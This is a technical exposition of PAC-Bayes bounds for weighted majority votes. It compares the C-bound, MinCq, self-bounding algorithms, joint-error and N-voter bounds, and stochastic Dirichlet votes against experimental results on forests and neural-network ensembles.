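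So a low empirical C-bound does not guarantee a low certified one. This is a serious problem for an algorithm that chooses the weights by minimising the empirical C-bound.

### How minimising the empirical C-bound can overfit

The empirical C-bound is zero whenever every training example has the same positive margin. Suppose there are m training examples and at least m voters, and that we can also use each voter's opposite, which is equivalent to allowing negative weights. Giving every example the same margin then means solving m linear equations in at least m unknowns. If the voters' predictions are varied enough, a solution exists for any labels, including labels decided by coin tosses, for which the true risk is 1/2.

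Germain and colleagues tried without success to minimise one of the PAC-Bounds. Its KL(Q‖P) term, which penalises weights that stray far from the prior, tended to outweigh the empirical C-bound. Their alternative algorithm, MinCq, first published in 2011, restricts the weights so that the bound no longer contains this term.

### MinCq

MinCq starts from n voters f₁, …, fₙ and their opposites −f₁, …, −fₙ, with a uniform prior over all 2n. It allows only quasi-uniform weights, meaning that the weights of each voter and its opposite sum to 1/n. Shifting weight within a pair changes the vote, but the divergence from the prior never exceeds ln 2.

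Germain and colleagues show that even this small term is unnecessary. The proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem must bound the average under Q of φ(f) = m·kl(R_S(f)‖R(f)). Reversing a voter changes its empirical error from q to 1 − q and its true error from p to 1 − p. Since kl(1 − q‖1 − p) = kl(q‖p), a voter and its opposite have the same φ. Shifting weight between them therefore leaves the average of φ the same under Q as under P, and the change of measure adds no divergence term. A similar argument applies to the disagreement. The resulting PAC-Bound 3 is a version of PAC-Bound 1 with square-root limits and no divergence term.

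The restriction excludes no votes, because any weighted vote has a quasi-uniform version that makes the same decisions and has the same C-bound. However, the margins of that version may be much smaller. For example, a vote that puts all its weight on one voter out of 100 has margins of ±1 in its ordinary form and ±0.01 in its quasi-uniform form. PAC-Bound 3 is then close to 1 for any ordinary sample size. Singling out a few voters therefore still loosens the bound, but through small margins instead of a large divergence.

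MinCq controls this by fixing the mean margin at a chosen value μ. Once the mean is fixed, the C-bound depends only on the mean squared margin, and minimising one minimises the other. If wᵢ is the weight of fᵢ minus the weight of its opposite, the margin on an example is y·Σ wᵢfᵢ(x), and the problem becomes

minimise Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ·avg[fᵢ(x)fⱼ(x)]

subject to Σᵢ wᵢ·avg[y·fᵢ(x)] = μ and −1/n ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1/n,

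where avg is the average over the training examples. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with a convex quadratic objective and linear constraints, and ordinary software can solve it. The labels appear only in the constraint on the mean margin. The objective depends on how often the voters agree, so MinCq favours voters whose mistakes do not coincide.

The value of μ determines how strongly the method limits overfitting. A small enough μ allows every vote, including one that has memorised random labels, because its weights can be scaled down to lie between −1/n and 1/n. A larger μ excludes votes that rely on a few voters or on large weights that nearly cancel. Germain and colleagues chose μ by five-fold cross-validation.

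Germain and colleagues compared MinCq with AdaBoost, using decision stumps as voters, and with support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. An SVM is also a kind of vote, in which each training example votes for its own label with a strength that depends on its similarity to the new input. For the SVM comparison, MinCq used the same similarity functions as voters. Because these voters depend on the training data, Germain and colleagues had to extend PAC-Bound 3 to cover them.

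| Tasks | Voters | Rival | Probability that MinCq is better | p-value of sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of MNIST digits | Stumps | AdaBoost | 99% | 0.00 |
| 45 pairs of MNIST digits | Gaussian similarity | SVM | 88% | 0.01 |
| 31 UCI data sets | Stumps | AdaBoost | 48% | 0.35 |
| 31 UCI data sets | Gaussian similarity | SVM | 54% | 0.36 |
| 4 sets of Amazon reviews | Linear similarity | SVM | 68% | 0.31 |

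MinCq was clearly better on the handwritten digits, where each task had 500 training examples, and about equal elsewhere. On the Amazon reviews, the test errors of MinCq and the SVM never differed by more than 0.002.

Minimising the C-bound therefore produces good classifiers, but it produced no useful guarantees in these experiments, where all the PAC-Bounds were close to 1. With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, PAC-Bound 3 subtracts about 0.17 from the mean margin to allow for sampling error, far more than the μ of about 0.0001 that cross-validation had chosen. The voters were individually weak, and a vote among weak voters has small margins even when it is accurate.

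Stronger voters gave tighter PAC-Bayes bounds. Germain and colleagues built 100 decision trees from 500 of the Mushroom examples, used 4,062 others to learn the weights, and kept the remaining 3,562 for testing. As they increased μ, PAC-Bound 2 fell below 0.2, although the empirical C-bound rose slightly, from 0.001 to 0.016. The test error was zero for most values of μ and always below 0.001. Zero test errors give a binomial bound of 0.0008, so even the tighter PAC-Bayes bounds were more than a hundred times looser than a held-out test. They were also too loose for choosing μ, for which Germain and colleagues continued to recommend cross-validation.

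### Minimising the certificate itself

A self-bounding algorithm, a term that Yoav Freund introduced in 1998, minimises its own certified bound and returns that bound with the classifier. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms*, built three such algorithms for the C-bound. All three use gradient descent, and they differ in the bound they minimise:

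- Algorithm 1 uses the C-bound with square-root limits on R(G) and d.
- Algorithm 2 uses PAC-Bound 1, which inverts kl exactly.
- Algorithm 3 uses PAC-Bound 2, with its joint limit on e and d.

In the central example with m = 1000, the square-root version gives 0.85, compared with 0.83 for PAC-Bound 1 and 0.68 for PAC-Bound 2.

The first obstacle is that all these bounds equal 1 wherever the upper limit on R(G) reaches 1/2, so the gradient there gives no direction for improvement. Viallard and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the limit approaches 1/2 and beyond, which pushes the search back to where the bound is informative. The penalty is used only in the search, so the certificate stays valid.

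Algorithm 2 also needs the value and the gradient of the inverted kl. Viallard and colleagues find the value by bisection, following 2018 work by Reeb and colleagues on Gaussian processes. They get the gradient by differentiating the inversion directly.

Algorithm 3 minimises PAC-Bound 2, which is itself a maximum over the pairs (e, d) that the data allow. At each step, it finds the pair that gives the largest bound for the current weights. It then adjusts the weights to push that pair out of the allowed region, either by moving the observed values away from it or by reducing the divergence. The theorem that usually justifies this alternation does not apply, because the inner function is not differentiable everywhere, but Viallard and colleagues report that this caused no trouble in practice.

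They tested the algorithms on 16 two-label tasks from UCI, MNIST and FashionMNIST (a set of clothing images), with between 107 and 30,162 training examples. They used half of each training set to grow 100 decision trees and the other half to learn the weights and compute the bound. The comparison included MinCq and two algorithms that minimise certified versions of simpler oracle bounds, 2R(G) and the 4e bound of Masegosa and colleagues. It also included CB-Boost, a 2020 algorithm that greedily minimises the empirical C-bound. According to Viallard and colleagues, CB-Boost handles larger data sets than MinCq and gives weight to fewer voters. MinCq and CB-Boost have no certificate, so their bounds below come from applying the bound of Algorithm 3 to the finished vote.

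| Algorithm | Mean test error | Mean bound | Bound on Heart (149 training examples) | Bound on MNIST 1 against 7 (13,007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0.062 | 0.526 | 0.976 | 0.161 |
| Algorithm 2 | 0.065 | 0.434 | 0.962 | 0.061 |
| Algorithm 3 | 0.059 | 0.378 | 0.955 | 0.038 |
| CB-Boost | 0.061 | 0.405 | 0.981 | 0.040 |
| MinCq | 0.078 | 0.925 | 1 | 0.994 |
| Certified 4e | 0.059 | 0.393 | 1.19 | 0.034 |
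| Certified 2R(G) | 0.083 | 0.313 | 0.787 | 0.043 |

Algorithm 3 had a lower bound than Algorithms 1 and 2 on every task, as the central example suggests. The square-root bounds were particularly loose on easy tasks such as telling 1 from 7, where errors are rare.

The factor-two certificate was lower than Algorithm 3's on 11 of the 16 tasks. Algorithm 3 gave the lower certificate on the three MNIST tasks and two of the three FashionMNIST tasks, where it had roughly 6,000 examples for the bound. Sample size cannot fully explain these results, since the factor-two certificate was also lower on the largest data set, at 0.413 against 0.492.

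These certificates belong to different votes, though, and the votes with lower certificates usually had higher error. The algorithm that minimises a bound on R(G) had a lower average certificate than Algorithm 3 but a higher average error. It doesn't account for voters correcting one another's errors, so it moves weight to the trees with the lowest individual error and loses much of the benefit of voting. In distinguishing the MNIST digits 4 and 9, its vote had a test error of 0.063, compared with 0.016 for Algorithm 3.

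The 4e bound was closer to Algorithm 3's. It was lower on 12 tasks, equal on one and higher on three (Credit, Glass and Heart), where the gaps were large enough to give Algorithm 3 the lower mean. Viallard and colleagues write that Algorithm 3 tends to give tighter bounds, which is true of the mean but not of most tasks. The average test errors were the same.

CB-Boost has no complexity term, so it is the most informative comparison for overfitting. Viallard and colleagues describe the certificates of both CB-Boost and MinCq as close to 1, but their results contradict this for CB-Boost. On the seven largest data sets, its bound was within 0.005 of Algorithm 3's, and its test errors were almost identical. Including the divergence in the objective made little difference on these data sets, probably because there was little to overfit. Each had thousands of examples for learning the weights,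 and with a uniform prior over 100 trees, KL(Q‖P) cannot exceed ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. This low limit may also explain why Viallard and colleagues could minimise PAC-Bounds that Germain and colleagues had found unusable with other sets of voters.

MinCq's poor results need a similar qualification, because it was too slow for the seven largest data sets and Viallard and colleagues trained it on only 400 examples from each. Its certificates are also weaker because quasi-uniform weights produce small margins. Removing the weight that cancels between opposite voters after training would enlarge the margins without changing the vote's decisions. This would add a few nats of divergence, and PAC-Bound 2 would also hold for the rewritten vote.

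Even the best of these certificates are far above the risks they bound. On the task of distinguishing 1 from 7, the vote from Algorithm 3 made about 11 errors on 2,163 test images. The binomial bound from those test errors is 0.008, while the vote's certificate is 0.038. Bastian and colleagues attribute the looseness of such certificates to using an intermediate quantity, such as the C-bound, in place of the vote's own risk.

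## Random forests and other votes: competing bounds

C-bound certificates lose most of their precision because the bound is a ratio of two quantities that both have to be estimated. Other bounds avoid the ratio, and some give better certificates even though they are weaker when the true quantities are known.

### Four times the joint error

Let W again be the total weight of the voters that are wrong on an example. If the vote errs, W is at least 1/2, so 4W² is at least 1. The mean of W² is the joint error e, so averaging over examples gives

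R(B) ≤ 4e.

Masegosa and colleagues call this a second-order bound because it applies Markov's inequality to W² instead of W. It holds for any number of labels.

The 4e bound is lower when voters make different mistakes, but the C-bound falls further. For 100 independent voters with a risk of 0.30 each, 4e is 0.37, compared with 0.60 for the factor-two bound and 0.05 for the C-bound. Adding more such voters lowers 4e only to 0.36, while the C-bound approaches zero.

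Bastian and colleagues give the order of the three oracle bounds. If R(G) ≤ d, then

C-bound ≤ 4e ≤ 2R(G),

and otherwise

2R(G) ≤ C-bound ≤ 4e.

The C-bound is never above 4e because the comparison comes down to (R(G)/2 − e)² ≥ 0. With two labels 4e equals 4R(G) − 2d, which is at most 2R(G) exactly when d ≥ R(G). We can check both cases with R(G) = 0.30:

| Disagreement d | Joint error e | C-bound | 4e | 2R(G) |
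|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

At d = 0.30, all three bounds equal 0.60. So when we know the true quantities, 4e is never tighter than both of the others, and any argument for using it has to be about estimating those quantities.

### Certifying a forest without a test set

A random forest grows each tree on examples drawn with replacement from the training set. Each tree's sample leaves out about 37% of the examples, and these "out-of-bag" examples can serve as its test data. Each tree is independent of the examples that test it, so the PAC-Bayes proof still works as long as m is the size of the smallest test set. Estimating the joint error of two trees requires examples that neither was trained on, and there are far fewer of those. With 56,000 training images from MNIST, every tree had at least about 20,400 test images, but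 some pairs shared only about 7,300.

Masegosa and colleagues grew forests of 100 trees on 17 data sets with 3,000 to 70,000 examples. All trees had equal weight, so KL(Q‖P) was zero. In each cell below, the first number comes from applying the oracle formula to the out-of-bag averages, with no allowance for sampling error, and the second is the published certificate. For two-label data, the C-bound column gives the best of three certified versions.

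| Data set | Smallest test set for a pair | Test error of the vote | 2R(G) | 4e | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (2 labels) | 3,360 | 0.169 | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.49 → 0.58 | 0.48 → 0.57 |
| Splice (2) | 293 | 0.030 | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.20 → 0.44 | 0.15 → 0.48 |
| MNIST (10) | 7,338 | 0.031 | 0.37 → 0.40 | 0.31 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.52 |
| Sensorless (11) | 6,112 | 0.001 | 0.044 → 0.054 | 0.013 → 0.028 | 0.012 → 0.031 |
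| Letter (26) | 2,032 | 0.036 | 0.37 → 0.42 | 0.36 → 0.47 | 0.36 → 0.84 |

The C-bound has the lowest first number on Splice, MNIST and Sensorless, but it did not give the tightest certificate on any of the 17 data sets. The 4e certificate was tightest on five and the factor-two certificate on eleven. On Protein, which has three labels, every certificate was above 1. The average tree was wrong 54% of the time on that data set, but the vote only 33%.

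The MNIST row shows what the quotient costs. Written with the joint error, the C-bound is (e − R(G)²)/(e − R(G) + 1/4). To be safe, the numerator needs a high value of e and a low value of R(G), while the denominator needs the opposite. The data allow e to lie between 0.064 and 0.090 and R(G) between 0.175 and 0.199, so the certificate is

(0.090 − 0.175²) / (0.064 − 0.199 + 0.25) ≈ 0.52.

A distribution of examples has only one joint error e, but the formula uses 0.090 for it in the numerator and 0.064 in the denominator. The 4e bound needs only the upper limit on e. It also benefits from e being small, because the kl form is more precise for rare events.

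With two labels, unlabelled examples can help here too, through the form 4R(G) − 2d. But this form needs a lower bound on d, which is fairly large when voting works well, and the sampling error of d shrinks only like 1/√m. Masegosa and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that this form helps only when the number of unlabelled examples exceeds the square of the number of labelled ones.

An easier remedy is to grow each tree on half as many draws, which leaves more examples for testing. On MNIST, the smallest test set for a pair of trees grew to about 20,300 examples. This change lowered the 4e certificate on 13 of the 16 data sets where it was below 1, though test error rose slightly. The certificate fell most on small data sets such as Splice, where it went from 0.44 to 0.36. On MNIST, the trees became weaker and the certificate rose to 0.38.

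All these values are far above the errors they bound. A binomial test-set bound computed on the 14,000 held-out MNIST images would be about 0.034, a tenth of the best certificate.

### What happens when a bound chooses the weights

To choose the weights, Masegosa and colleagues replaced the exact kl inversion with a looser form that is easier to minimise:

R(B) ≤ 4 · ( e_S / (1 − λ/2) + [ 2·KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ] / ( λ(1 − λ/2)m ) ),

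where e_S is the joint error on the sample. It holds for all weights and all λ between 0 and 2 at once. The program alternates between the best λ, which has an explicit formula, and gradient steps on the weights. If one common sample supplies all the joint errors, the problem for fixed λ is convex in the weights. With out-of-bag samples it need not be, and the search may stop at a local minimum. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives the same bound and notes that the kl form is tighter, so it makes sense to return to that form for the final certificate, as Masegosa and colleagues did.

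The next table gives test errors for the same forests after reweighting.

| Data set | Equal weights | Weights minimising the 2R(G) certificate | Weights minimising the 4e certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.031 | 0.160 | 0.032 |
| Letter | 0.036 | 0.150 | 0.038 |
| Splice | 0.030 | 0.113 | 0.030 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.040 | 0.072 | 0.040 |
| Sensorless | 0.0013 | 0.0130 | 0.0012 |

Minimising the factor-two certificate made the forest worse on every data set except Mushroom, where no vote made any test errors. As in the self-bounding experiments, the weight moved to the few trees with the lowest individual error. Minimising the joint error favours spreading the weight over trees that fail on different examples, because a tree paired with itself has a joint error equal to its own risk.

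Minimising the 4e certificate avoided the damage but did not noticeably improve the forests. Trees in a forest are interchangeable by design, so equal weights are hard to improve on.

### Removing the quotient

The C-bound and 4e turn out to be members of one family. Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021), in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*, subtract a free number μ below 1/2 before squaring. If W is at least 1/2, then (W − μ)² is at least (1/2 − μ)², so

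R(B) ≤ ( e − 2μR(G) + μ² ) / (1/2 − μ)².

Setting μ = 0 gives 4e. The best choice is

μ = R(G) − ( e − R(G)² ) / ( 1/2 − R(G) ),

and substituting it gives back the C-bound exactly. For R(G) = 0.30 and e = 0.10, the best μ is 0.25 and the bound is 0.0125/0.0625 = 0.20, as before. For e = 0.20 the best μ is −0.25 and the bound is 0.73.

The denominator now contains only μ, which we choose. The numerator needs an upper limit on e and one limit on R(G), which is a lower limit if μ is positive and an upper limit if μ is negative. No quantity has to be both large and small at the same time. Both limits hold for every μ, so searching for the best μ does not reduce the confidence level.

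The next table applies this to the previous section's example, which has an empirical Gibbs risk of 0.30, an empirical disagreement of 0.40, KL(Q‖P) = 5 and δ = 0.05. PAC-Bound 2 is the best of Germain and colleagues' C-bound certificates that need no extra data.

| Labelled examples m | 4e | Bound with free μ | PAC-Bound 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
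| 100,000 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| No sampling error | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With 1,000 examples, the best μ is zero. A positive μ helps only if the upper limit on e is below half the lower limit on R(G), and this sample is too small to establish that. When μ is zero, the bound is 4e with a slightly worse confidence term, because it has to allow for two estimates. A positive μ tightens the bound when there is more data, though in this example PAC-Bound 2 improves even more because it limits e and d jointly.

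Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that the free μ gave a tighter certificate than 4e for only four of 16 forests. The largest improvement was on Adult, where the certificate fell from 0.570 to 0.551, still above the factor-two certificate of 0.439. They also repeated the reweighting by the factor-two bound. On MNIST, the reweighted vote had a certificate of 0.380, barely below the 0.396 that Masegosa and colleagues had reported for equal weights, but its error was five times that of the equally weighted vote.

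Wu and colleagues have a second version, which estimates the whole numerator at once. For a pair of voters, they take the product of (1 if the first is wrong, otherwise 0, minus μ) and the same expression for the second. The average of this product is the numerator. It takes more than two values, so they replace the kl theorem with a new one, the PAC-Bayes-Bennett inequality, which gives a tighter limit when the variance is small. For a loss whose values span a range of length b,

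true average ≤ sample average + V·(e^(γb) − γb − 1)/(γb²) + [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ] / (γm),

where e^(γb) is an ordinary exponential, V is the average variance of the loss, and γ is a positive number fixed in advance. For pairs of voters, the divergence is again doubled. V is itself unknown and needs a separate bound, and trying several values of γ needs a union bound. Wu and colleagues blame mainly the union bounds for the result, which was a looser certificate than 4e on all 16 forests (0.28 against 0.18 on SVMGuide1, one of the smallest data sets). The votes it produced were often slightly more accurate than those from 4e, but by at most 0.0015, and equal weights did at least as well on 12 of the 16.

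Weighting matters more when the voters differ in quality. A second experiment combined seven classifiers of five kinds, including nearest-neighbour rules, a decision tree and logistic regression. On Splice, equal weights gave a test error of 0.106, minimising 4e gave 0.075, and minimising the Bennett version gave 0.069. The free-μ bound was usually tighter than 4e, but its search was less reliable. On Sensorless, its mean error over ten runs was 0.109 with a standard deviation of 0.276, compared with a mean of 0.021 for the other two. These figures suggest that nine runs were normal and one had an error of about 0.9, which is chance level for 11 labels.

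### Drawing more than two voters

Any bound based on pairs of voters is blind to larger groups. Shawe-Taylor and Hardoon in 2009, and Lacasse and colleagues in 2010, instead drew N voters for each example and asked how often at least half of them are wrong. Their bound is usually called the binomial bound, but it is unrelated to the binomial test-set bound, so "N-voter bound" is a clearer name here. Let

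b_N = the average over examples of Σ (N choose k) · W^k (1 − W)^(N−k), with k running from N/2 to N.

If the vote errs, W is at least 1/2, so at least half of the N draws are wrong with probability at least 1/2. Therefore R(B) ≤ 2b_N.

The N-voter bound can distinguish votes that have the same C-bound. The two votes constructed earlier with R(G) = 0.30 and d = 0.40 both have a C-bound of 0.20, though one ties on 20% of the examples and the other is always right. With N = 100, the N-voter bound is 0.22 for the first vote and 0.027 for the second.

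The random object is now a list of N voters, so the divergence penalty grows to N·KL(Q‖P), by the same argument that doubled it for pairs. With KL(Q‖P) = 5 and N = 100, the penalty is 500 nats, and the certificate for the perfect vote is 0.87 with 1,000 examples and 0.06 with 100,000. A smaller N lowers the penalty but makes b_N less informative about the vote. A large N does not remove the factor of two, because if the vote never ties, b_N approaches the vote's true risk as N grows, and the bound approaches twice that risk.

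### Putting the randomness on the weights

All the bounds so far treat the weights as probabilities for drawing voters. *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* (Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues, 2021) instead draws the weights themselves at random. P and Q become distributions over lists of weights, each draw gives a complete majority vote, and the ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average risk of these votes. The resulting bound has no factor of two or four, and no multiple of the divergence.

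To compute the average training error, they use the Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter αⱼ per voter. The average weight of a voter is αⱼ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and larger parameters make the draws vary less. On a given example, the total weight of the wrong voters follows a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the sums of αⱼ over the wrong voters and over the correct ones. The probability that a drawn vote errs is therefore

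Pr(W ≥ 1/2) = I( Σ αⱼ over correct voters, Σ αⱼ over wrong voters ),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function at 1/2, which standard software can evaluate. For three voters of whom one is wrong, the probability is 0.25 if every αⱼ is 1 and 0.031 if every αⱼ is 10. The formula is smooth in the parameters, so gradient descent can minimise the certificate directly.

However, steadier votes increase the divergence term in the bound. Raising every parameter from 1 to 10 favours no voter over any other, but it produces a divergence of 1.6 nats for three voters and 76 nats for 100. Zantedeschi and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence grows with the number of voters and does not account for redundancy, so it is as large for a hundred near-copies of one classifier as for a hundred different ones.

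A toy problem with two interlocking half-circles of points illustrates the method, using decision stumps as voters. With 16 stumps, the certificate was 0.45 for the factor-two bound, 0.54 for the 4e bound, 0.56 for the C-bound, 0.25 for the N-voter bound and 0.03 for the new method. The first three gave weight to too few stumps to separate the classes. With 128 stumps, the new method's certificate rose to 0.09, whereas adding stumps made the other four slightly tighter.

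This bound covers a random predictor that draws new weights for every input. For the single vote that uses the average weights, Zantedeschi and colleagues can prove only a bound twice as large.

### Certifying one sampled vote

Bastian and colleagues, writing in 2026, remove the remaining randomness by drawing the weights once and keeping them. The theorem they need is a disintegrated PAC-Bayes bound, meaning one that holds for a single draw from Q instead of the average over Q. It is the same kind of result as Alquier's theorem for one classifier drawn and then kept. Let w be the drawn list of weights and let φ(w) = m·kl(R_S(B)‖R(B)) for its vote. Averaging e^φ(w)·P(w)/Q(w) over draws from Q gives at most the average of e^φ under P, because Q cancels, and the mean of that over samples is at most 2√m. Markov's inequality, applied this time to the sample and the draw together, then gives with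 probability at least 1 − δ

kl( R_S(B) ‖ R(B) ) ≤ [ ln( Q(w)/P(w) ) + ln(2√m/δ) ] / m.

The guarantee holds for one draw from the Q that the algorithm outputs. Someone who drew 20 votes and kept the one with the lowest certificate would have to divide δ by 20.

The logarithm of Q(w)/P(w) depends on which w is drawn, which makes training less stable. A second version replaces it with the Rényi divergence, which, like KL(Q‖P), compares the whole distributions. With the settings in the experiments, this also raises the confidence term from ln(1/δ) ≈ 3 nats to about 15.

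### The 2026 comparison

Bastian and colleagues tested these methods on 15 data sets from UCI, LIBSVM (another public collection) and Fashion-MNIST. For the nine two-label tasks, the voters were decision stumps with ten evenly spaced thresholds per feature. For the six tasks with more labels, they split the training data in half, grew a forest on each half and certified it on the other. This certificate bounds the average risk of the two votes. The table gives certificates followed by test errors, both in per cent and averaged over ten runs. "One vote" is the version with ln(Q(w)/P(w)).

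| Data set | 2R(G) | 4e | N-voter, N = 100 | Random weights | One vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms (stumps) | 12.3 / 4.6 | 21.0 / 4.6 | 11.4 / 1.1 | 4.7 / 1.3 | 6.0 / 1.9 |
| Haberman (stumps) | 75.7 / 25.5 | 110.6 / 24.4 | 80.4 / 26.5 | 42.2 / 26.7 | 51.5 / 26.8 |
| Adult (stumps) | 46.9 / 22.1 | 53.3 / 17.0 | 41.0 / 16.2 | 24.8 / 22.3 | 26.8 / 24.1 |
| Splice (stumps) | 54.7 / 22.3 | 63.7 / 12.8 | 46.4 / 7.1 | 32.1 / 14.4 | 29.3 / 10.1 |
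| Pendigits (forests) | 21.7 / 8.3 | 17.4 / 3.0 | 9.0 / 3.2 | 4.8 / 3.4 | 5.1 / 3.4 |
| MNIST (forests) | 47.2 / 22.4 | 44.8 / 14.3 | 30.8 / 14.5 | 15.9 / 14.9 | 16.0 / 14.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST (forests) | 53.2 / 25.3 | 58.7 / 21.1 | 44.3 / 21.3 | 22.6 / 21.4 | 22.6 / 21.4 |
| Protein (forests) | 112.6 / 54.4 | 138.6 / 63.5 | 127.3 / 59.3 | 59.0 / 54.8 | 59.2 / 55.4 |

The direct methods gave much tighter certificates on every data set, often by a factor of two or more. Keeping one vote instead of redrawing the weights barely loosened the certificates with forests, but loosened them more on small data sets such as Haberman, which has only 306 examples. The single vote had the better certificate only on Splice, and this looks like an accident. The standard deviation for random weights there was 22.7 points, which suggests that one of the ten runs failed completely and the other nine had certificates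 of about 25%.

Bastian and colleagues describe the test errors as comparable, which is fair for most of the data sets if we leave out the factor-two method, but clearly not for Adult. There, three of the four direct methods had a test error of exactly 24.07% in all ten runs, and 24.08% of the people in the data set belong to the smaller class. These votes almost certainly gave everybody the same label, so the tightest certificates for Adult belong to some of the least useful votes. The N-voter method found a vote with 16.2% error but could only certify an error of at most 41.0%.

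On Protein, the factor-two, joint-error and N-voter certificates were all above 100%, so they are vacuous in the strict sense. The direct certificates were about 59%, which is below the 67% error of guessing uniformly among the three labels but above the 54% error of always predicting the most common label. None of the votes had an error below 54% either, whereas Masegosa and colleagues' forest had reached 33% on the same data. The forests in the 2026 study were also much weaker on MNIST, with errors of 14% to 15% for most methods instead of 3%.

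The MNIST certificate of 16.0% is close to the bound of about 15.3% that a test set of 14,000 images would give for an error of 14.8%. It is also nearly a test-set bound itself. If the forests' error on the opposite half equalled their test error, the certificate would allow only about 14 nats of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) across both forests. The weights had hardly moved from the prior, and the trees had done nearly all the learning on data that the bound did not use.

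Bastian and colleagues left the C-bound out of their study because the available algorithms for minimising it handle only two labels and scale poorly to large data sets. But nine of their data sets had two labels, and PAC-Bound 2 applies to any finished vote, regardless of how its weights were chosen. They could therefore have included the C-bound in the comparison on those nine without a new algorithm.

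## Votes among neural networks

The C-bound tightens the step from the Gibbs classifier to the majority vote. For a deep network, most of the looseness arises earlier, in the step from training error to Gibbs risk, where the divergence KL(Q‖P) enters the bound. The C-bound does not change that step. Certifying the C-bound also requires a lower bound on the disagreement, in which the divergence is doubled.

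### The MNIST network as a vote

For a network with 600 hidden units, Dziugaite and Roy found a posterior with a training error of 0.028 and a divergence of 5,144 nats. With 55,000 training images, this certified a Gibbs risk of at most 0.161. We can treat networks sampled from this posterior as voters. As an illustration, we assume that two randomly sampled networks give different labels to 4% of the training images.

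The certified disagreement is then the smallest d for which kl(0.04‖d) is at most about 2 × 5,144/55,000 ≈ 0.19, which is 0.00014. With d practically zero and r = 0.161, the C-bound becomes

1 − (1 − 2r)² = 4r(1 − r) ≈ 0.54.

The factor-two bound is 0.32. PAC-Bound 2, which limits the joint error and the disagreement together, is even worse, at about 0.66, because it applies the doubled divergence to both.

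Using unlabelled images to estimate d more precisely would not help much. Even if we knew that d was exactly 0.04, the C-bound would still be 0.50. The C-bound beats the factor-of-two bound only when d exceeds the certified risk of 0.161. If the copies' true error equals their measured test error of 0.034, they can disagree on at most 6.6% of images, so d cannot exceed a certified risk this far above the true error.

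With the true values, R(G) = 0.034 and d = 0.04, the C-bound is 0.056, which is tighter than the factor-two bound of 0.068. With the same training error and disagreement, the certified C-bound would also be tighter only if the divergence were below about 14 nats.

### Ensembles of separately trained networks

A divergence that small is easy to get if the voters are a few trained networks. In a deep ensemble, several networks are trained separately from different random initial weights and then vote. If we fix the networks before drawing a fresh labelled sample, P and Q only have to distribute voting weight among them. For five networks and a uniform prior, KL(Q‖P) is at most ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats, however many parameters each network has, and it is zero if the networks have equal votes.

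Suppose the average network has a risk of 0.05, so the factor-of-two bound is 0.10. The C-bound is tighter, at 0.080, if the disagreement d is 0.06, but looser, at 0.120, if d is 0.04.

The next table gives certificates at 95% confidence for five equally weighted networks in the favourable case, d = 0.06. These certificates assume that the fresh sample has exactly the same averages and that the vote is wrong on 4% of it.

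| Method | True quantities known | 10,000 fresh labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Factor two | 0.100 | 0.119 |
| C-bound, separate limits (PAC-Bound 1) | 0.080 | 0.138 |
| C-bound, joint limit (PAC-Bound 2) | 0.080 | 0.111 |
| Four times the joint error | 0.080 | 0.105 |
| Factor 5/3, for five equal votes | 0.083 | 0.099 |
| Counting the vote's own errors | 0.040 | 0.043 |

The factor 5/3 comes from an idea that Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, apply to weighted votes in general. A vote among five equal voters can err only if at least three are wrong. The wrong voters then hold at least 0.6 of the weight, not just 0.5, so R(B) ≤ R(G)/0.6. For unequal weights, they search for the most even split of the voters into two groups by weight, and the weight of the heavier group replaces 0.6.

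The C-bound also did poorly in their experiments on real votes. On the Adult data, the certificate was 74.5% for the C-bound, 46.9% for the factor of two and 23.2% for their own method. On Cod-RNA, it was 63.7%, 40.2% and 24.7%, respectively. Each method trained its own vote, and theirs favours uneven weights, which can reduce accuracy. On Adult, their method's vote had a test error of 21.7%, against 15.8% for the vote that minimised the joint-error certificate.

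Counting the vote's errors is by far the best option in the table and needs only the same fresh labels, so the C-bound is not needed for a guarantee even in this favourable case. It may still help explain when an ensemble is worth training.

### How much trained networks disagree

*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of the ratio d/R(G) for several kinds of ensemble. With two labels, the C-bound is tighter than the factor-of-two bound exactly when this ratio is above 1. With more labels, the version of the C-bound that compares the wrong weight with 1/2 can be tighter only if the ratio is above 1, but a ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee it.

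The ratio depended heavily on whether the networks fitted their training data perfectly. Theisen and colleagues trained ensembles of five 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying their width and the batch size. The ratio was below 1 only for networks with zero training error, and it often fell sharply once the networks were large enough to reach it. They also fine-tuned 25 BERT language models, each pretrained from a different initialisation, on seven language tasks whose datasets were small relative to the model. The ratio was below 1 on every task.

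Bayesian ensembles, whose members are random draws from a posterior over the weights, had ratios above 1 on both CIFAR-10 and film reviews. These members do not fit the training data perfectly. Random forests kept their advantage even when every tree fitted its own training sample perfectly, because a tree stops growing at that point, whereas a network can still be made larger.

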